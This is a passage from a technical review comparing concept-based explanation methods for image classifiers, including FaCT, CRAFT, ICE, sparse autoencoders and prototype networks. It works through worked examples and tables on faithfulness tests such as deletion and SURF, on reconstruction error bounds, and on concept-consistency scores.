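Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used trained B-cos versions of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer without changing their weights. They trained autoencoders at several depths of each network on activations from ImageNet's training images, and were more likely to select activations from locations that contributed more to the prediction. The encoder usually kept 16 or 32 codes per location.

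Adding the autoencoder to FaCT's B-cos network reduced ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% at every reported layer. The B-cos network is itself slightly less accurate than an ordinary network. Böhle and colleagues measured a loss of 0.2 percentage points for ResNet-50, 0.8 for DenseNet-121 and 1.2 for a transformer of the kind FaCT uses, all trained on a standard schedule.

Keeping more codes at each location makes FaCT more accurate but gives the user more concepts to read. With 16 codes at each location on a 7 × 7 grid, up to 784 different concepts could be active in one photograph. Many of them matter little to any one class, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that far fewer accounted for 80% of the positive contributions to a logit.

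The autoencoder adds little computing time. DenseNet-121 processed 50,000 images in 104 seconds without it and in 108 to 112 seconds with it. Preparing the autoencoders is more demanding, since the stored activations for a single layer took up to 170 GB. FaCT also worked on photographs of 200 bird species, where it lost less than 1% in accuracy at the two later layers tested.

### The basketball photograph

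FaCT misclassified a photograph of basketball as volleyball, with logits of 3.7 for volleyball and 3.0 for basketball. The researchers displayed six concepts, four of them common to both classes, from the 12 that contributed most to each logit. The photographs that most activated the shared "jerseys" concept included both sports, which supports the idea that the concept isn't specific to one sport.

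The FaCT paper also applies CRAFT to the same photograph, using an ordinary ResNet-50. CRAFT found what looked like a "floor" concept for basketball and another for volleyball, but its explanation didn't link the two. With FaCT, a user can subtract one class's concept contributions from the other's to see which concepts make up the 0.7 difference between the logits.

The published percentages are shares of the positive contributions only, so they can differ from a concept's share of the logit. Suppose a logit of 3 consists of positive contributions totaling 5 and negative ones totaling −2. A concept that contributes 0.5 then has a published share of 10%, although it is 17% of the logit.

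### The study with volunteers

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also asked 38 volunteers to rate concepts from DenseNet-121 for interpretability and consistency on a scale from 1 to 5. The study covered 200 randomly chosen FaCT concepts, half from an early layer and half from a late one, and 60 channels of the original B-cos network. The volunteers saw the ten images that most activated each concept or channel. They rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the channels in both layers.

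To test the pixel maps, the researchers showed each FaCT concept with maps to some participants and without maps to others. The maps helped most in the early layer, where they raised the average rating by about half a point. Early concepts are often simple patterns that could be anywhere in a photograph, so it may be hard to see what the images have in common without the maps. With the maps, the rating rose from 2.0 to 5.0 for a concept representing plain backgrounds and from 1.8 to 4.3 for one representing upward-facing curves.

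These gains may be somewhat inflated. The plotted comparison includes only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without maps, and the four examples shown are those that improved most. With about four people in each group, some of the low scores will have been due to chance, and a second group would probably have rated those concepts higher even without maps. The volunteers also only reported whether they found a concept interpretable, whereas participants in the CRAFT study had to name concepts or use them to predict the network's answers.

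### What would happen if a concept changed

A concept's contribution is exact for the image it came from, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing the concept. In the example, yellow contributes 1.92 to the logit of 3, but removing it lowers the logit by 2.35. Setting yellow's code to zero leaves the activations (1.8, 0). The weighted sum falls to 1.08 and the cosine falls from 1 to 0.6, so the new logit is 0.65. Removing wheel instead lowers the logit by 1.46, although wheel contributes only 1.08. The two losses add up to 3.81, more than the whole logit.

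The difference arises because FaCT treats the cosine as a fixed multiplier when it calculates contributions, even though the cosine depends partly on the concepts. Attention in a transformer raises a similar issue. A concept might affect the output only by changing which locations the later layers draw on, and its contribution could then be zero.

An exact sum does not prove that the logit has been divided correctly, either. The weights (1, 0.5) also turn (1.8, 2.4) into 3, but they would give wheel 1.8 and yellow 1.2. FaCT's division is better justified because it comes from the weights the layer actually applies.

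Finding out whether a concept has a causal effect therefore requires a separate experiment. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly points out that the images that activate a code most can look coherent even if the code has no influence on the prediction. FaCT makes the experiment easy because a user can change a code and rerun the later layers. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used deletion tests to check the concept contributions. But setting the "yellow" code to zero differs from repainting the bus, which would change the pixels and potentially many other codes.

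### Which network the explanation describes

FaCT's explanations are exact for FaCT itself but only approximate for the B-cos network from which it was made. In the example, the first layer's activations were (1.8, 3.2), but the autoencoder replaced them with (1.8, 2.4). Without the autoencoder, the logit would have been 3.61 instead of 3. The two contributions fully explain the 3 but not the missing 0.61. This matters only if people classify images with the original network instead of FaCT.

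FaCT also can't explain an ordinary network that is already in use. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, show that such a network can still serve as a starting point. They remove its bias terms, raise B from 1 to 2 and train it further. Compared with training a B-cos network from scratch, conversion reached the same accuracy 4.7 times as fast for a DenseNet-121 and 9 times as fast for a vision transformer. But the further training changes the weights, so the converted network may reach its answers differently from the original.

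### Concepts that are always present or hard to understand

A few of FaCT's concepts contribute to every decision. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts represent the average activation. If so, the network still contains the constant vector, even though the equations no longer include it. The contributions still add up to the logit, but part of each logit comes from concepts that don't distinguish one photograph from another.

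Böhle and colleagues had seen something similar in B-cos networks without autoencoders. Some of these networks learned to use the edges of the image, which are always present, to add a large positive amount to every class's logit. The pixel contributions showed this correctly, but the maps highlighted image borders instead of objects. The problem was solved by changing the training targets so that training pushed the network less toward strongly negative logits for the wrong classes. Nobody has yet shown that a similar change would remove FaCT's always-active concepts.

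Other concepts make no sense to people, and the volunteers gave them low ratings. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suggest training the network and the autoencoder together, with a penalty that favours interpretable concepts, but they don't know whether a network without the confusing concepts could be as accurate.

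## How the methods compare on faithfulness

FaCT computes its concept contributions while making the prediction, but most other methods have to estimate them afterwards. Researchers check these estimates in two ways. In a deletion test, they remove the concepts from most to least important. If the order is right, the output should fall steeply at first. In a surrogate test, they leave the image unchanged, compute an output from the explanation by a fixed rule, and measure how far it is from the model's own output.

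Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found that each paper on automatic concept discovery used its own faithfulness test. ACE covers a concept's pixels with grey, MCD fills them in with plausible content, and HU-MCD makes the network ignore them. CRAFT sets the concept's coefficient to zero. ICE and ConceptSHAP use different surrogate models. The published scores therefore can't be compared with each other.

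### Deletion tests

Fel and colleagues made the first broad attempt at a common standard in 2023, in *A Holistic Approach*. They treated concept scores as inputs to the rest of the network, so that any heatmap method could rank concepts instead of pixels. They adapted seven of these methods, along with three tests. Deletion sets concepts to zero one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. Insertion starts with every concept at zero and adds them back. The third test removes random groups of concepts and checks whether the change in output correlates with their assigned importance. On a ResNet-50, all three tests gave better results at later layers.

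Fel and colleagues proved that four ranking methods get the best possible result on all three tests for the layer just before the final weighted sum. Two of these are occlusion, which deletes a concept and records the change, and gradient times input, which multiplies the logit's sensitivity to a concept by the amount of that concept. At this layer, each concept adds a fixed amount to the logit, and both methods recover that amount.

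Suppose three concepts contribute 4, 1 and −3 to a logit of 2. Deleting them in that order takes the logit to −2, then −3, then 0. CRAFT's Sobol indices ignore direction, so they rank the −3 above the 1. Deleting the concepts in the Sobol order takes the logit to −2, then 1, then 0. The ranking by contribution does better because it leaves the concept that lowers the logit until last.

However, deletion and insertion test only the order in which a method ranks concepts by importance. Multiplying every importance score by 100 would not change the result, and the best possible ranking of a set of meaningless concepts would still count as optimal.

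Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used deletion to test FaCT's contributions on 400 photographs, eight from each of 50 ImageNet classes. They compared FaCT's ranking of concepts with rankings by saliency (the gradient that underlies TCAV) and by Sobol indices, using the same concepts so that only the ranking differed. Removing concepts in the order FaCT ranked them made the top logit and overall accuracy fall more steeply, on both DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50. The advantage was largest in the early layers. Part of the advantage came from the few concepts that are active in every image, but FaCT's ranking still did best when the researchers left those concepts in place.

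The two methods compared with FaCT's contributions, saliency and Sobol indices, were fairly weak alternatives. Saliency does not account for how much of a concept is present, so it can rank a barely visible concept first. The Sobol indices were estimated from only 4 sampling designs, compared with the 32 that CRAFT uses for its short lists, because even 4 required more than 32,000 runs of the network per image. The comparison also left out occlusion and gradient times input. It therefore shows that FaCT's contributions rank concepts better than two common alternatives, but not that they do so better than the best available method.

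### Two objections to deletion

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether. They first object that nobody knows how to delete a concept. Setting its score to zero should remove it completely and leave the others untouched, but concepts often share activations. In the earlier ICE example, wheel was (2, 0, 1) and yellow was (0, 1, 1). Deleting yellow also lowers the third activation, which a later layer might use to detect wheels. Averaging over the values the concept could realistically take would be more accurate, but it takes a lot of computation.

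The other objection is that deleting a concept can produce activations unlike any the network has processed before. A nonlinear network may behave unpredictably on them, so a large fall in the logit may reflect the unusual activations instead of the concept's importance. Kumar and Ahuja cite work on heatmaps in which researchers exploited this by changing how a model behaved on unrealistic inputs. The explanations then no longer revealed that the model relied on undesirable features for realistic inputs.

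This second objection is much weaker when a test deletes concept scores just before the final layer. That layer computes a weighted sum, so deleting a concept subtracts exactly its contribution, even if the resulting activations are unfamiliar. The objection applies fully to tests that grey out pixels and to deletions at earlier layers, where FaCT's advantage was largest.

Some researchers replace concepts instead of deleting them. *Why Fake?* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, combines the concept coefficients from one image with the remaining activations of another. If the coefficients contain the information the detector uses, its prediction for the combination should match its prediction for the image that supplied the coefficients. The two matched in 87.34% of cases. The coefficients at least come from a real image, although the combination may still be unusual.

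A control also helps, because without one a drop in accuracy might only show that removing any concepts lowers it. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares removing the top concepts with removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts that also contributed positively.

A deletion test can also be circular. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) defines a logit as the sum of its concept scores, subtracts the largest scores, and reports the fall in the logit as a measure of faithfulness. The fall necessarily equals the sum of the subtracted scores, so it shows how concentrated the scores are. It can't show whether CLIP's own prediction depended on something else.

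### SURF: rebuilding the output

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. It computes each class's logit from the explanation as

ŷᵢ = bᵢ + αᵢ₁cᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂cᵢ₂ + …

Here cᵢ₁ is the score of class i's first concept, αᵢ₁ is that concept's stated importance, and bᵢ is the constant from the network's final layer. The formula has no adjustable parameters. Kumar and Ahuja want it to be simple because it represents the calculation a reader would have to do mentally. If getting from the explanation to the prediction requires a complicated function, the reader still doesn't know how the model reached that prediction.

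SURF then measures two errors across all classes. The logit error is the average absolute difference between the surrogate's logits and the network's. For the probability error, SURF converts both sets of logits to probabilities, adds up the absolute differences and halves the total. If the network gives "school bus" 0.9 and "van" 0.1, and the surrogate gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the probability error is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3, because the surrogate has moved 0.3 of the probability from "school bus" to "van". The two errors complement each other because, with 101 classes, the predicted class has less than 1% of the weight in the logit error, while logit differences for classes with very low probabilities barely affect the probability error.

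To check the measure, Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. The first was perfectly faithful because it copied the final layer of a ResNet-50. It had one concept per class, whose direction was that of the class's weight vector and whose importance was the vector's length. The second kept these directions but used random importances between 0 and 1, and the third also randomised the directions. Each cell below gives the share of images for which the surrogate and the network predicted the same class, followed by the probability error.

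| Explanation | SURF | ICE's test | ConceptSHAP's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 |
| Random importances | 97.5%, 0.862 | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 |
| Random importances and directions | 1.3%, 0.883 | 3.3%, 0.882 | 97.6%, 0.125 |

ICE's test rebuilds the activations from the concept scores and runs the final layer on them. It doesn't use the importances, so it can't detect errors in them. ConceptSHAP's test relies on its small additional network, with about a million trained parameters, and gave the random explanation a much higher score than the perfect one. The network could in principle have learned the exact answer from the perfect explanation, so the low score there may mean that its training failed. But the 97.6% for random concepts shows that a test with a trained network can give a meaningless explanation a high score.

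Only SURF ranked the three explanations correctly. This was an easy test for SURF, though, because the perfect explanation had exactly the form that SURF's formula assumes.

### Seven methods on the same test

Kumar and Ahuja applied SURF to seven methods, with five concepts per class. CDISCO, the only method not covered earlier, finds perpendicular directions much as PCA does and ranks them by gradients. The first four columns show results for a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object, and the last shows results for a MobileNetV2 that detects attributes of faces.

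| Method | Same top class | Rank correlation of classes | Logit error | Probability error | Accuracy, face attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.002 | 3.40 | 0.932 | 50.7% |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.005 | 3.28 | 0.882 | 51.0% |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.068 | 3.19 | 0.878 | 19.6% |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.093 | 3.33 | 0.628 | 76.1% |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.145 | 2.60 | 0.426 | 96.6% |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.149 | 1.97 | 0.384 | – |
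| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.366 | 1.04 | 0.195 | 81.9% |

ICE's surrogate nearly always predicted the same class as the network, but it assigned 63% of the probability to the wrong classes. Even the sparse autoencoder misplaced about 20% of it. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful to the network.

The sparse autoencoder's lead depends on the task and the measure. MCD did better on face attributes. On two other object classifiers, VGG11 and InceptionV3, the autoencoder again had the lowest probability errors (0.567 and 0.226), but it matched the network's top class for only 62.4% and 72.0% of images, compared with 83.3% and 89.1% for MCD.

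A third task was to estimate a person's age from a photograph, using a vision transformer. The age computed from the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO's. The network's estimates differed from the true ages by 5.14 years on average, so the best explanation's average difference from the network was about 70% of the network's own error. ICE and CRAFT couldn't be used for this task because they need non-negative activations.

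Adding concepts often didn't improve faithfulness. For CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE, at least one of the two errors barely improved or got worse. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, and Kumar and Ahuja suggest choosing the number of concepts at that point. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD when both had few concepts and less faithful when both had many, which qualifies its earlier success on deletion tests.

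### Whether the importances are in the right units

SURF multiplies each concept's score by its importance, which makes sense only if the importance is a weight on the logit. According to the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja used TCAV scores as the importances for ICE and Sobol indices for CRAFT. A TCAV score is a share of images and a Sobol index is a share of variance, and neither was designed as a multiplier. Kumar and Ahuja did use the logit weights themselves for MCD and HU-MCD.

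The school-bus example from ICE shows how much this matters. The photograph had average coefficients of 1 for wheel and 2 for yellow, the logit weights were also 1 and 2, and the constant was 1:

| Importances used | Wheel | Yellow | Surrogate's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit weights | 1 | 2 | 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 = 6 |
| TCAV scores | 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Sobol indices | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 2 + 1 = 2.94 |

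The concepts and their amounts are the same in every row.

Even a uniform change in the scale of the importances can cause a large probability error. Suppose a network gives one class a logit of 8 and a hundred others a logit of 0, so the first class has a probability of 0.97. Halving every importance reduces its logit to 4 and its probability to 0.35. The probability error is then about 0.61, close to ICE's 0.628, although the classes are still in the same order. Kumar and Ahuja's own check also found a large error even with perfect directions. When only the importances were random, the probability error was 0.862, almost as high as when everything was random.

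This choice may have disadvantaged ICE most. Kůr and colleagues say ICE's explanations show each concept's logit weight and contribution, while Fel and colleagues and Kumar and Ahuja say ICE uses TCAV. If SURF had used the logit weights, its formula would have given the same result as ICE's own test at this layer, because rebuilding the activations and then applying the final layer amounts to a single weighted sum. The choice may also explain why adding concepts didn't help ICE under SURF. In Kůr and colleagues' experiments, which rebuilt the activations, the output error fell for every method as the number of concepts grew.

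A reader can't reconstruct the logit from a Sobol index of 0.94 either, as Kumar and Ahuja could point out, and this is a real limitation of CRAFT's explanations. But the index is meant to measure which concepts matter, and it can do that correctly without reproducing logits. A fairer comparison would let each method fit one scale factor per class before measuring the error.

The objection doesn't apply to MCD and HU-MCD, which had the right units and still misplaced 43% and 38% of the probability. Kumar and Ahuja left out these methods' residuals because a reader can't interpret them, so the errors show how poorly the displayed concepts account for the output. The supplement doesn't specify how Kumar and Ahuja chose importances for the sparse autoencoder, which makes its lead harder to interpret.

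### Concepts used outside their own class

SURF calculates its errors from the logits for all 101 classes. Most of the seven methods are class-specific, so SURF has to apply the concepts for school buses, for example, to photographs of pianos and dolphins. With these methods, 100 of the 101 logits for each photograph come from concepts fitted to other classes. Kumar and Ahuja give this as a main reason for the poor results.

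Whether this is fair depends on the question the explanation is meant to answer. If someone asks why the network chose "school bus" over "van", the explanation has to be accurate for the van logit too, and class-specific concepts are at a real disadvantage. If someone only asks what made the bus logit high, the error in the piano logit is irrelevant. Sparse autoencoders learn from images of all classes, so SURF tests them on the kind of data they were trained on.

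SURF also covers only the final layer, where the network computes a weighted sum. At earlier layers, a concept's effect can depend on what else is in the image, and Kumar and Ahuja leave that case to future work. They didn't test FaCT, and SURF would need some changes before it could be used for that, because it assumes each concept has one fixed importance per class, while FaCT's weights vary from image to image.

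FaCT's experimental evidence therefore comes from the kind of test that Kumar and Ahuja reject, and their own test doesn't cover the layers where FaCT did best. FaCT's sums are exact because of its architecture, regardless of the results of either test.

### What a good reconstruction guarantees

Kůr and colleagues take a mathematical route. They consider any method that turns activations into concept scores and can rebuild the activations from them, and they define three errors, each a root mean square over a set of images. The reconstruction error is the distance between the true and the rebuilt activations. The fidelity error is the difference between the network's output and the output it gives when it receives the rebuilt activations. The model completeness error is what remains when the best possible function predicts the output from the concept scores. The bound applied earlier to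 ICE is the right-hand part of their result:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

L is again the largest change in output that a unit change in the activations can cause.

The proof has two steps. First, one way to predict the output from the concept scores is to rebuild the activations and run the rest of the network on them, so the best predictor's error is no larger than this one's. Second, the rest of the network increases any distance by at most a factor of L, so this predictor's output error is at most L times the error in the rebuilt activations.

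Suppose a layer has two activations and the logit is 3a₁ + 4a₂. L is then 5, the length of the weight vector (3, 4). The only concept records a₁, and the reconstruction sets a₂ to zero. The value of a₂ is 0.5 in half the images and 1.5 in the other half, independently of a₁.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Root mean square of 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.12 |
| L × reconstruction error | 5 × 1.12 | 5.59 |
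| Fidelity error | Root mean square of 4 × 0.5 and 4 × 1.5 | 4.47 |
| Completeness error | Best function adds 4, which leaves errors of −2 and 2 | 2.00 |

The best function does better than the reconstruction because it can add the average of the missing part, but it can't recover how a₂ varies.

Kůr and colleagues measured how tight the bounds are on an ImageNet ResNet-50, using five methods with 5 to 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the upper bound just before the final layer and about a tenth one stage earlier. Much of the reconstruction error lay in directions that the final layer hardly uses, and at the earlier stage, errors at different locations also partly cancelled out. A user who relies on the bound could therefore reject a good set of concepts, and it is easy to measure the fidelity error directly. Replacing the reconstruction with a newly fitted function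 reduced the error by at most about 9%, although a better function might exist.

A second result concerns the individual contributions:

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

The attribution error is how far the sum of the concept contributions, plus a constant, is from the network's logit. The additivity error is how far that same total is from the logit computed from the rebuilt activations. If both the reconstruction and the rest of the network are weighted sums, the additivity error is zero. In the experiments, contributions from methods of this type added up almost exactly to the rebuilt logit, but that logit differed from the network's own by about 6. A low additivity error therefore doesn't guarantee a low attribution error. The test was demanding because at most 50 concepts had to cover all 1,000 classes.

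At earlier layers, the additivity error can be large even when the reconstruction is perfect. When the bus logit was 10 × max(wheel, yellow) and both concepts were present, insertion gave contributions that added up to 20, so the additivity error was 10. Kůr and colleagues also bound this error, using how quickly the network's slope can change. The bound doesn't apply to functions with sharp corners, such as the maximum. Adding this bound to the fidelity error gives a bound on the attribution error. In their experiments with a nonlinear reconstruction, the combined bound was hundreds of times larger than the measured attribution error.

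### What the guarantee leaves out

These errors are all averages, so a set of concepts can have a low error and fail badly on an unusual photograph. The results also don't apply to TCAV, which cannot rebuild the activations. For a concept bottleneck model without a side channel, the fidelity and completeness errors are always zero, because the model predicts the class from the concept scores alone.

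A more serious gap is that the concepts can be meaningless. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) shows that enough random concepts can recover a network's output exactly if the activations vary in only a few directions. Suppose every activation vector is some multiple z of (2, 1, 2). A concept with the random weights (0.3, −1.2, 0.7) scores 0.6z − 1.2z + 1.4z = 0.8z. Dividing by 0.8 gives z, which determines every activation and logit. The completeness error is zero, although the concept has no meaning. In the paper's experiments, bottleneck models with random concepts also reached competitive accuracy.

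Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore check the image-to-concept step separately. If the concept labels come from another dataset, they measure how easily a classifier can tell that dataset's images from the task's images, since a concept learned on very different images may not transfer. If a vision-language model supplies the labels, they look for systematic mistakes. Random mistakes can cancel out during training, but if the model always labels "sky" and "clouds" together, the bottleneck learns to confuse them.

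The table below combines these results with the tests of the image-to-concept step from the earlier sections. "Exact" means the explanation shows the model's own arithmetic, and "approximate" means it relies on an estimate or tests have found a gap.

| Method | Image-to-concept step | Concept-to-output step |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Approximate: the direction may mix related concepts | Exact for the effect of a tiny change; size of the contribution untested |
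| ACE, ICE, CRAFT | Approximate: pixel locations are estimates | Approximate for ICE and CRAFT; ACE untested with a surrogate |
| ProtoPNet | Approximate: the displayed patch may miss the pixels behind the score | Exact |
| Concept bottleneck models | Approximate: a score may depend on the wrong part of the image | Exact if the class logit is a weighted sum of the concept scores alone |
| Sparse autoencoders | Approximate: codes match human labels only partly; pixel locations untested | Approximate at the final layer; earlier layers untested with SURF |
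| FaCT | Exact for pixels, apart from a small gap in transformers; names approximate | Exact for FaCT itself, approximate for the network it was made from |

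## Whether the concepts are the same from image to image

Even a faithful explanation can use a concept that stands for different things in different images. Researchers have measured this consistency in two main ways. One compares the location of a concept with object parts that people have marked by hand. The other uses a second neural network to measure the similarity between the regions that activate the concept.

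### Comparing prototypes with marked parts

Huang and colleagues developed the first approach for prototype networks. They used the bird dataset, in which people have marked the positions of 15 parts, such as the back, breast, eye and leg. For each prototype and photograph, they enlarged the similarity map to the size of the photograph, placed a 72 × 72 pixel box around the point of highest similarity, and recorded which marked parts lay inside it. The box covers about a tenth of a 224 × 224 pixel photograph.

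For a prototype p and a part i, the share of photographs in which the part lies in the box is

aᵢ(p) = (test images of p's class with part i in the box) / (all test images of p's class)

A prototype is consistent if at least one part has a share of 0.8 or more. A network's consistency score is the percentage of its prototypes that are consistent.

Suppose a species has 30 test photographs and the beak lies in a prototype's box in 26 of them. The share is 26/30 = 0.87, so the prototype is consistent. If the beak were in the box in only 23 of the 30, the share would be 0.77 and the prototype would not be consistent.

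A second score measures stability under perturbation. Let o(x) be a list of 15 zeros and ones that records which parts are in the box for photograph x, and let ξ be random noise. The stability score is

average over all prototypes of (share of test images with o(x) = o(x + ξ))

A photograph counts as unchanged only if the whole list of parts in the box stays the same after the noise is added. If the box contains the beak and the eye before the noise is added but only the beak afterwards, the photograph counts as changed. A prototype whose list stays the same in 18 of 30 photographs contributes a score of 0.6 to the average.

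The table shows results for a ResNet-34 on bird images. Deformable ProtoPNet builds each prototype from several pieces that can shift relative to one another, and TesNet builds its activation space from a set of basis concepts. The last row comes from Tan and colleagues, who evaluated their post-hoc prototypes with the same scores.

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
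| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, revised ProtoPNet | 52.9% | 66.3% | 82.3% |
| Huang and colleagues, full model | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |
| Tan and colleagues, post-hoc prototypes | 62.3% | 79.5% | 82.3% |

Across five underlying networks, only 15% to 32% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent. For the yellow-billed cuckoo, Huang and colleagues found one prototype that matched the head in 97% of the test photographs and another whose match shifted between the wing, the belly and the feet. A user who saw only the first would think the model's prototypes were more consistent than they are.

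Much of the later improvement in consistency came from simple changes to ProtoPNet. A different similarity function, a penalty for prototypes that resemble each other, and different training settings were enough to raise its consistency from 15.1% to 52.9%.

The full model adds two changes. The first makes each class's logit depend only on that class's own prototypes. In ProtoPNet, a prototype for a chipping sparrow's wing should match that wing but not the nearly identical wing of a field sparrow, and this conflict can push it towards a different feature. Removing the conflict raised consistency to 67.5%. The second change trains the late feature map to preserve the spatial pattern of an earlier one, so that locations with different activations early in the network remain different later. This raised consistency to 70.6%.

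Huang and colleagues also observe that more accurate prototype networks tend to be more consistent, but high accuracy alone does not show that a network's prototypes are consistent. An ensemble of five ProtoTrees with a stronger underlying network reached 87.2% accuracy, but only 16.8% of its prototypes were consistent. A single version of their own model had almost the same accuracy, 87.1%, and a consistency of 56.9%.

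Tan and colleagues report consistency scores of 50% to 65% over the five networks for their prototypes, which are adjusted NMF directions. They found an advantage over the revised ProtoPNet, but Huang and colleagues' full model was more consistent on all five networks. The NMF-based prototypes were more stable than the full model's on four of the five. Tan and colleagues used three prototypes per class and Huang and colleagues used ten, so the two models had to find different numbers of distinct parts.

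### What the part scores miss

The scores depend on box size and on how often a part is visible, which have little to do with the concept itself. A box that covers a tenth of the photograph can hold several parts of a bird's head, so a prototype that moves between the beak and the eye may still count as consistent. A prototype for a leg fails if the leg is hidden in more than a fifth of the photographs, even if the prototype finds the leg whenever it is visible.

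The stability score has a similar flaw. If the box contains no bird part before or after the noise is added, both lists are 15 zeros and the prototype counts as stable, even if it has moved from a branch to the sky.

Both scores also rely on the enlarged similarity map, which may highlight the wrong pixels. This matters most for ProtoTree, whose maps did little better than random pixels in Xu-Darme and colleagues' tests, so some of its poor consistency may come from the maps instead of the prototypes. Schlinge and colleagues' adapted consistency score should reduce this problem. They locate prototypes with the more accurate PRP heatmaps and consider only the five most active prototypes in each image.

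A larger limitation is that someone has to mark the parts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that the labels in PartImageNet, a version of some ImageNet classes with marked parts, didn't cover many FaCT concepts, such as ship masts, helmets and grass. Other concepts were narrower than the labelled parts, such as the white stripe on a dog's face or the windows of a minivan. A concept can pick out such a feature every time and still fail, because the test is based on the assumption that every good concept is one of the listed parts.

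Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also object that the scores work only for class-specific concepts. The formula does assign each prototype to one class and use only that class's photographs. But Huang and colleagues report scores for ProtoPool, whose classes share prototypes, so sharing alone doesn't rule out the test. The test is feasible for birds because all the species have the same 15 parts. Scoring a concept shared by buses, bicycles and office chairs would require a common list of parts for all three, and a concept such as "shoreline" has no object to divide into parts.

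### The C² score

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues introduced the C² score to measure consistency without needing images with marked parts. It uses DINOv2 to describe each region of an image with a vector. Another network, LoftUp, refines this coarse grid of vectors to one per pixel.

For each image, the score takes the concept's heatmap, rescales it to add up to 1, and uses it to average the DINOv2 vectors:

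E(I) = Σₚ m(p) · v(p)

Here m(p) is the heatmap's value at pixel p of image I, and v(p) is the DINOv2 vector there. If three quarters of the heatmap lies on a wheel and one quarter on the road, E(I) is 0.75 times the average vector for the wheel plus 0.25 times the one for the road. C² uses only the regions that the heatmap highlights, whereas the MonoSemanticity score for sparse autoencoders compares whole images.

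The next step compares the images in pairs:

consistency = Σ S(I) · S(J) · cos(E(I), E(J)), over all ordered pairs of different images I and J

S(I) is the concept's activation in image I, rescaled so that the values for all images add up to 1. Images that activate the concept more strongly therefore get more weight.

Suppose a wheel concept is active in three images, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

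| Pair | Product of weights | Cosine | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| First and third | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.080 |
| Second and third | 0.06 | 0.7 | 0.042 |

The contributions add up to 0.257. Each pair occurs twice in the sum, once in each order, so the consistency is 0.514.

The result of 0.514 looks low for regions with cosines of 0.7 to 0.9 because the formula, as printed, leaves out the comparison of each image with itself but doesn't adjust for the missing weight. Even if all three regions were identical, the result would be 2 × (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.06) = 0.62. Dividing 0.514 by 0.62 gives the weighted average of the cosines, 0.83. The effect shrinks as the number of images grows. With ten equally active images the maximum is 0.9, and with a hundred it is 0.99.

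The last step subtracts the consistency of a random concept, which highlights random regions. This is necessary because two random regions from photographs of school buses resemble each other more than two from unrelated photographs. The random concept's consistency was 0.0005 for images from all ImageNet classes and averaged 0.40 within a single class. The first number is close to zero partly because Parchami-Araghi and colleagues subtract the dataset's average DINOv2 vector beforehand. Without that step, the refined vectors were somewhat similar even for unrelated objects.

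A method's C² score is the average consistency of its concepts minus the matching random baseline. The wheel concept above has a consistency of 0.514, so it would score about 0.51 if it were shared by all classes and 0.514 − 0.40 = 0.11 if a method had found it within one class.

### FaCT compared with other methods

The main comparison used the last block of a ResNet-50. The network was a B-cos ResNet-50 for FaCT and for the channels of the original B-cos network, and an ordinary ResNet-50 for CRAFT and Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP). CRP treats each channel as a concept and traces its activation back to the pixels. CRAFT extracted 16 concepts for every ImageNet class.

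For each concept, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used the 5% of activating test images with the highest activation, with a minimum of ten images where possible. They excluded concepts active in fewer than five images. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 on average, compared with 0.09 for the B-cos channels. They also scored higher than those of CRAFT and CRP, whose results the paper shows as distributions.

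Other layers and data gave similar results:

| Network and layer | B-cos channels | FaCT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last block, ImageNet | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| DenseNet-121, third of four blocks, ImageNet | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-34, third of four blocks, birds | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34, last block, birds | 0.32 | 0.58 |

The advantage over B-cos channels is the strongest of these results because both sets of concepts are shared between classes, use the same kind of heatmap, and come from the same underlying network. This supports the idea that the autoencoder separates patterns that single channels mix together.

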